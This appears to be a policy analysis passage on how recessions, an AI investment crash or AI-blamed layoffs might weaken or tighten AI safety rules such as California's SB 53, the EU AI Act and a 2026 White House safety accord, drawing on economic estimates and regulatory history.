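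On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an AI safety accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

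The accord had no deadlines at first. On December 3 the White House announced some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and publish a timeline for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

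The accord sets no deadline for the audits, so a company could hire an auditor on time and still have no finished audit years later. Each company also chooses its own auditor and writes its own minimum standards. Companies choose their financial auditors too, but those auditors have had a supervisor since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. If a signatory misses a date, the likely consequence is embarrassment. The dates are still somewhat useful because outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, and a promise with a deadline is harder to drop quietly.

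### "Would risk recession"

The most direct use of recession as an argument came during the boom. In late November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, posted on X that AI-related investment accounted for half of US economic growth, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. He wrote that a reversal "would risk recession" and that the country must not go backwards. Less than three weeks later, Trump signed the order against state AI laws. The order gave Sacks's office a role in deciding which laws to challenge.

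The claim about recession is plausible, but AI investment would have to fall sharply. Suppose the economy grows by 2 percent a year and rising AI investment contributes 1 point of that. If AI spending then stays flat, its contribution drops to zero and the economy still grows by 1 percent. Output shrinks only if AI spending falls by more than it rose the year before. Layoffs and falling share prices would make the damage worse than in this example. But much of the money buys imported chips, so foreign producers would bear part of the fall in spending.

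Sacks's post did not mention any particular rule. It supports lighter regulation only if regulation would cause the reversal, which is much less plausible for the laws now in force. Publishing a safety plan and reporting incidents costs very little compared with building data centers. Investment is more likely to collapse because customers won't pay enough for AI or lenders lose confidence. A rule that kept powerful models off the market for months could matter more, but SB 53 does not do that.

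The argument is still politically useful, because a government can cite a future recession as a reason to avoid rules today. In the lobbying models, politicians ease rules after profits fall, but here profits and investment were rising, and the size of the boom was the reason for caution. This looks more like the loosening that Dagher found in financial booms.

### The sell-off of November 5, 2026

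Investors showed how much they feared stricter rules on November 5, 2026, when the Nasdaq fell by more than 5 percent in a day. The fall gives opponents of regulation a striking number to quote. It reveals less about the cost of AI rules than it seems to, because share prices reflect both how likely investors think a rule is and how much they think it would cost:

fall in value = increase in the chance of strict rules × loss in value if they come

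A 5 percent fall in share prices could mean that strict rules became 50 percentage points more likely and would lower prices by 10 percent, or that they became 10 points more likely and would lower prices by half. Because share prices measure expected profits, they leave out most of the harm that a safety rule would prevent. A rule that stopped a dangerous but profitable product would lower share prices even if the public gained far more than shareholders lost.

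A market fall can still change policy quickly. In April 2025 the Nasdaq dropped by more than 5 percent on two days in a row after Trump announced new tariffs, and within a week he paused most of them. He could pause the tariffs alone, and he could abandon the accord the same way, but he can't suspend SB 53. The White House kept the accord after the November sell-off, and four weeks later it set the dates for auditors and safety teams. These voluntary steps were probably far too mild to frighten investors, so they don't show that the administration would stand by a costly rule.

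### How well the rules are built to last

The table rates each instrument on the features that helped or hurt safety rules in other industries. "Statutory force" is strong if only a legislature or a court can remove the duty. An elected attorney general counts as moderately independent, since local voters can remove one but the president and the governor can't. The EU's high-risk duties have strong legal backing and many enforcers, but they have already been delayed because they depend heavily on outside standards. California's law avoids this dependence by letting companies write their own safety plans, which also makes it less demanding.

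| Instrument | Statutory force | Fixed dates | Sunset | Independence of the enforcer | Number of enforcers | Dependence on outside standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU bans | Strong | In force, newest from December 2026 | None | Moderate | Many: mainly national authorities | Low |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Strong | In force since August 2025 | None | Moderate: AI Office, inside the Commission | One | Low: a voluntary code fills the gap |
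| EU high-risk duties | Strong | December 2027 and August 2028, after one delay | None | Moderate | Many: national authorities and the AI Office | High |
| California's SB 53 | Strong | In force since January 2026 | None | Moderate: elected attorney general | One | Low |
| New York's RAISE Act | Strong | January 2027 | None | Moderate: elected attorney general, with an office under the governor | One, plus the oversight office | Low |
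| Colorado's 2026 law | Strong, but narrow | January 2027, after a delay and a rewrite | None | Moderate: elected attorney general | One | Low |
| June 2026 draft bill | None yet | None yet | Preemption ends after three years | Undecided | Fewer, while state laws are preempted | Undecided |
| June 2026 order on voluntary vetting | None for developers | Up to a month before release | None, but a president can revoke it | Low: agencies under the president | None that can compel a developer | Low |
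| White House accord | None | December 2026 and January 2027, but none for finishing audits | None, but companies can leave | Low: auditors whom the companies hire | None that can impose a fine | Low: companies write their own |

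## What three kinds of downturn would do to AI rules

The cause of a downturn would largely determine which AI rules governments weaken. A recession might start outside the AI industry, for example after an oil shock. Investment in AI might collapse, with or without a wider recession. Or companies might lay off large numbers of people and blame AI while the AI industry stays profitable.

### How much US growth depends on AI

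If AI investment is holding up the economy, a collapse in that investment would cause a recession and give politicians a strong reason to protect the industry. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali 2026) reports that AI-related investment accounted for over 90 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025. *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*, by the investment firm Apollo, attributes to AI spending about 1.3 of the 2 percentage points by which the economy grew over three more recent quarters.

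The economist Jason Furman arrives at a much smaller number, mainly by subtracting imports. In the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, according to Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*. Furman assumes that 75 percent of this money bought imports, which add nothing to US output. The rest comes to

1.3% × (1 − 0.75) ≈ 0.3% of GDP

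The boom in share prices also matters because people spend more when their shares gain value, as Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute explains. With that effect included, Furman estimates that AI has raised GDP by about 0.6 percent.

The larger claims about AI's contribution to growth probably don't subtract imports. They also express that contribution as a share of growth, which looks large whenever the rest of the economy is weak, as it was in early 2025. AI was not the only support for growth in the third quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent and consumer spending at 3.8 percent, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026).

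If the data center boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter point in the year after, according to Furman's simulation. An economy growing by 2 percent would slow to 1.5 percent, well short of a recession. But Furman cautions that this is just one model, and it treats a bust as a boom in reverse. A real crash could do more damage by bringing down lenders.

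It could also destroy more wealth than AI has created. Ramzanali cites an estimate that a fall as steep as the dot-com bust would cost American households over $20 trillion. If they cut spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, a common rule of thumb, they would spend $600 billion less. That is about 2 percent of GDP, enough to cause a recession unless interest rate cuts made up for it.

### Who would lose money in a crash

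Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection that the build-out will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, making it larger relative to the economy than the railroad boom. Technology companies used to pay for data centers out of profits. But in 2026 most of the large cloud companies spent more cash than they took in, according to European Central Bank findings cited in Croucher's *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (2026).

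They borrow the difference, some of it indirectly. The Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* describes a common arrangement in which a separate company builds the data center with money from investors and private lenders, while the technology company holds a minority stake and signs a long lease. Meta financed a $27 billion data center in Louisiana in a similar way, and the debt does not appear on its balance sheet. Ramzanali reports at least $120 billion of such debt across the industry. AI developers depend on lenders too. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's build-out, much of it arranged before the company's revenue surged.

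If shareholders bear most of the losses, a crash would resemble the dot-com bust. If the losses also reach the insurers, pension funds and banks that fund the private lenders, it would look more like 2008, and governments would be under much more pressure to step in. The BIS bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (January 2026) judged the risks to financial stability to be moderate.

### A recession that starts elsewhere

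Few people would blame AI companies for a recession caused by expensive fuel. The closest precedent is the 2020 recession, when regulators granted temporary relief from rules and no crackdown followed.

People who think slumps weaken rules would expect AI rules to loosen in this kind of downturn, but the lobbying models predict that relief goes to declining industries, and AI might be the strongest industry left. Masur and Posner think easing rules stimulates the economy most in a sector that the downturn hasn't hurt, so AI companies could present lighter rules as a recovery plan. The theory that crashes tighten rules predicts little change, because nobody would be angry at AI companies for causing the slump. If politics matters most, the Trump administration would renew its attempt to override state AI laws and cite the recession as a new reason. The Democratic majority that takes over in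 Congress in January 2027 would probably resist.

The EU's high-risk duties would be the most vulnerable, because a European recession would add to the existing reasons for delaying them again. The New York and Colorado laws start on January 1, 2027, so companies will probably have prepared for them before a new recession could change the politics.

Budget cuts could also weaken state enforcement. New York could understaff its new AI office, and California's attorney general could put off costly investigations without anyone amending SB 53.

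### A collapse in AI investment

The dot-com bust is the closest match for a crash mostly confined to the industry. Silicon Valley lost 200,000 jobs, and about 4,800 of the 7,000 to 10,000 internet companies started during the boom had disappeared by mid-2003, according to Ramzanali.

After such a crash, distressed companies would ask for relief, as we would expect if slumps weaken rules. The public might also demand stricter laws, but probably not the ones that AI safety researchers want. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, did not regulate internet products. If investors lose their savings on AI shares, Congress is more likely to regulate hidden debt than to require tests for dangerous capabilities.

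The political view predicts a stalemate in Washington. Until January 2029, a strict federal law would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Such a law would still be possible, as President Bush showed by signing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

The market falls of November 2026 are a small preview of how a downturn could affect AI rules. In the third week of that month, the Nasdaq lost 10 percent, its steepest weekly drop since 2020. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) argue in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* that the government was already rescuing the industry through a "covert bailout", the law professor Cheryl Block's term for help through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition. Over the summer, the SEC exempted certain data center debt from important requirements. On November 12, a week after the first big fall, the White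 House urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents.

The SEC acted before the sell-off, which fits the political view better than the idea that falling profits lead to relief. The timing of the liability proposal is consistent with a response to the sell-off, but one case can't establish that it was one. Whatever prompted it, the proposal could weaken safety without changing any safety law, because the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason to keep their systems from breaking into other companies' computers.

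Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer also count a bill that speeds up permits for energy projects and data centers. Congress had approved it by December 1, according to Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*. Raskin (2026), in *The AI Bailout begins with BAAJA*, objects that it removes environmental protections that give the public a say in where data centers go. But the bill is weak evidence that a falling market leads to relief. Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced it in September, before the sell-off, and it could make data centers pay about $35 billion more toward power lines over a decade than under current policy, according to an estimate that one of its sponsors cited to Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*.

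A cash rescue would meet opposition from both left and right. In October, two House Democrats introduced a nonbinding resolution against bailing out AI companies or their lenders (Luckey, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*, 2026). *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argues that refusing a rescue could help Democrats build a lasting majority. The conservative columnist Daniel Horowitz also warned against a bailout in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* (2026).

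If this opposition leads politicians to rule out cash, they may be tempted to loosen rules instead, because doing so costs the Treasury little and few voters notice. Because the White House accord is voluntary, it would probably weaken long before SB 53.

### Layoffs blamed on AI

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Fortune reported in December. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people a month. The count misses companies that stopped hiring. But *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) also found small and mixed effects on the labor market. The paper, by Federal Reserve economists, relies mostly on analysis from June.

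What the public blames for a downturn may matter more politically than its true cause. Interviewed by Hendrix in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (2026), Ramzanali suggested that some companies blame layoffs on AI because it "sounds like a good reason to lay people off." If enough employers did this, an ordinary recession could lead to a backlash against AI.

The public is already uneasy about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Voters also backed limits on data centers in the November midterms, and AI shares then fell sharply (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). However, unemployment was low at the time, and respondents did not have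 to choose between safety and jobs in either poll question. In the recession of 2009, Americans stopped preferring environmental protection to economic growth.

If mass layoffs were blamed on AI, stricter rules might save jobs, whereas officials normally go easy on companies to save them. In Peltzman's model, high AI profits and angry voters both lead to tighter rules. The theory of declining industries also implies tighter rules, since workers in the occupations losing work would seek protection from AI much as textile makers sought protection from imports.

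The factory closures of the early 1980s are the nearest precedent. In 1988 Congress required large employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. By then the recession had been over for more than five years, and Democrats had regained the Senate in 1987. That timing fits the political view well. The law gave workers some warning but did not stop companies from closing plants.

Rules on hiring software and workplace monitoring would probably get stricter. Rules meant to prevent catastrophes might not, because people who fear for their jobs may care less about distant dangers, as Kahn and Kotchen found for climate change. Laws like SB 53 would then be most at risk, more from neglect than from repeal.

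### Plans for the aftermath

Ramzanali wants Congress to write its response to an AI crash before one happens, arguing that it put the Dodd-Frank Act together too quickly to consider larger changes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was an exception, since Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed such an agency before the 2008 financial crisis.

The plan would ban the circular deals in which chip and cloud companies invest in their own customers, if those deals helped cause the crash. It would force companies to separate AI software from chips and data centers, much as the Glass-Steagall Act separated ordinary banking from investment banking. For example, Alphabet would have to sell its cloud business, and Nvidia would have to sell its stakes in AI developers. The government would turn abandoned data centers into a public computing service, and a new agency would oversee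 digital markets.

These proposals mostly concern finance and competition. They would make it harder for one company's losses to spread, but none of the main proposals would require developers to test for catastrophic risks. Separation might reduce the money available for safety, because an independent developer could no longer rely on a rich parent company. Congress could make the new agency responsible for safety, but it would have to protect the agency's funding better than it protected the consumer bureau's.

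Some AI safety advocates also see a crash as an opportunity. They expect AI executives to lose political influence briefly, and hope to ally with artists, environmentalists and workers to win limits on computing power, stronger product liability and approval of models before release. But they also reason that the public may doubt after a crash that very powerful AI is possible, which would make rules against its dangers harder to pass than rules on copyright or jobs.

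That difficulty would be smaller if the crash were purely financial. Croucher argues that the technology can thrive while many of the companies financing it fail. People would then still see capable systems in use, so they would find it easier to take the dangers seriously.

### The argument for easing the rules

Supporters of lighter rules think strict ones delay the benefits of new technology. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Rinehart (2026) used the example of factories, which were slow to reorganize around electric motors. Rinehart says this changed only after 1914–17, when looser regulation allowed companies to experiment. But the economist Paul David, whose 1990 article Rinehart cites, instead attributed the timing to a fall in the real price of electricity from state-regulated utilities, as large power stations replaced generators inside factories.

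Another argument for easing rules in a downturn is that they can threaten an AI company's funding. Investors lend to the company because they expect it to sell products soon, so a rule that delays a release makes the loan riskier. When credit is scarce, that added risk may be enough to stop a project. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer report that in November, as share prices fell, Trump assured AI companies and their investors of his continued support.

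This could be a serious objection to requiring approval before release, but it has little force against SB 53, which doesn't delay sales. Suppose that complying with every AI safety law cost the industry $1 billion a year, an invented figure that is probably too high. Five large cloud companies expected to spend about $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to Ramzanali. Suspending all the laws would save the equivalent of about 0.14 percent of that.

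Masur and Posner would also want governments to try ordinary stimulus first. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve was still raising interest rates, so it had plenty of room to cut them, though inflation above its target might have made it hesitate.

### How AI differs from steel, cars and banks

The AI industry is unusually concentrated. Ramzanali reports that three companies earn 88 percent of the revenue from foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind most AI products. A small group can easily organize its lobbying, but regulators can also watch it closely. OSHA must cover millions of workplaces, while a few dozen inspectors could follow every leading AI developer. The companies also disagree about regulation. Anthropic, for example, endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

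Competition with China gives AI companies an argument for relief from regulation, whether the economy is strong or weak. Steelmakers and carmakers also faced foreign rivals, but imported cars had to meet American safety standards. A Chinese developer that trains and uses its models in China can avoid US rules. In a recession, an American company could claim that a costly rule threatens both jobs and national security.

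The worst harms from AI may be rare and severe, which makes it hard to notice when weaker rules have raised the risk. Suppose a rule lowers the yearly chance of a disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent, and a government suspends it for three years. The chance of getting through those years without a disaster is

with the rule: (1 − 0.01)³ ≈ 97%

without it: (1 − 0.02)³ ≈ 94%

The suspension would most likely look harmless, and the industry could cite the years without a disaster as evidence that the rule was unnecessary. But if a disaster would cost $1 trillion, the extra risk has an expected cost of about $29 billion, nearly ten times the $3 billion firms would save at $1 billion a year. These numbers are invented, but any rule against rare accidents has this problem. A rise in factory injuries, by contrast, might show up in the figures within a year or two.

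AI developers also employ many of the people who check whether their models are safe. Both SB 53 and the White House accord rely on this internal work. Ramzanali expects cloud companies to respond to a bust by cutting research and other activities that don't bring in money. Cohn and Wardlaw found that injuries rise when companies are short of cash, which suggests that safety work could suffer too, even if no government changed a rule.

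A bust would also slow the training of new models, which might delay more dangerous ones. In metal mines, slower work improved safety more than reduced safety spending harmed it. The result could be different for AI, because existing models would stay in use and a developer short of cash might rush its next product to market.

### Early signs

The table lists what each view predicts for the first year or so of a downturn.

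| What to watch | Slumps weaken rules | Crashes tighten rules | Politics matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | States of both parties ease them, especially where unemployment rises most | States tighten them if the public blames AI | Republican and Democratic states move apart, even with similar unemployment |
| SB 53 enforcement | Fewer cases as the state's budget shrinks | More cases after a scandal | Changes follow elections |
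| EU high-risk duties | Governments seek another delay even if standards are ready | The December 2027 date holds if the public blames AI companies | Any delay follows a change of government or pressure from Washington |
| Hearings in Congress | Mostly about lost investment | Mostly about what executives did | The subject changes with party control in January 2027, before the economy does |

State laws should provide the best test, because states can have different governments but similar unemployment. There are still few of them, though, and California gets a new governor in January 2027. If a recession began that winter, it would be hard to tell whether the economy or the new governor had changed the state's policy.

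Companies' documents could give an earlier warning. SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its safety plan to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If several developers removed tests soon after losing funding, safety would be weakening before any government acted. New York also asks employers that report mass layoffs whether automation was a cause, and their answers could show when companies start blaming AI more often.

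To tell whether a downturn had weakened enforcement, someone would need to have counted enforcement cases, incident reports and safety staff before it started. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so without those counts, a recession year with few cases could mean that enforcement had weakened or that the law had never produced many cases.
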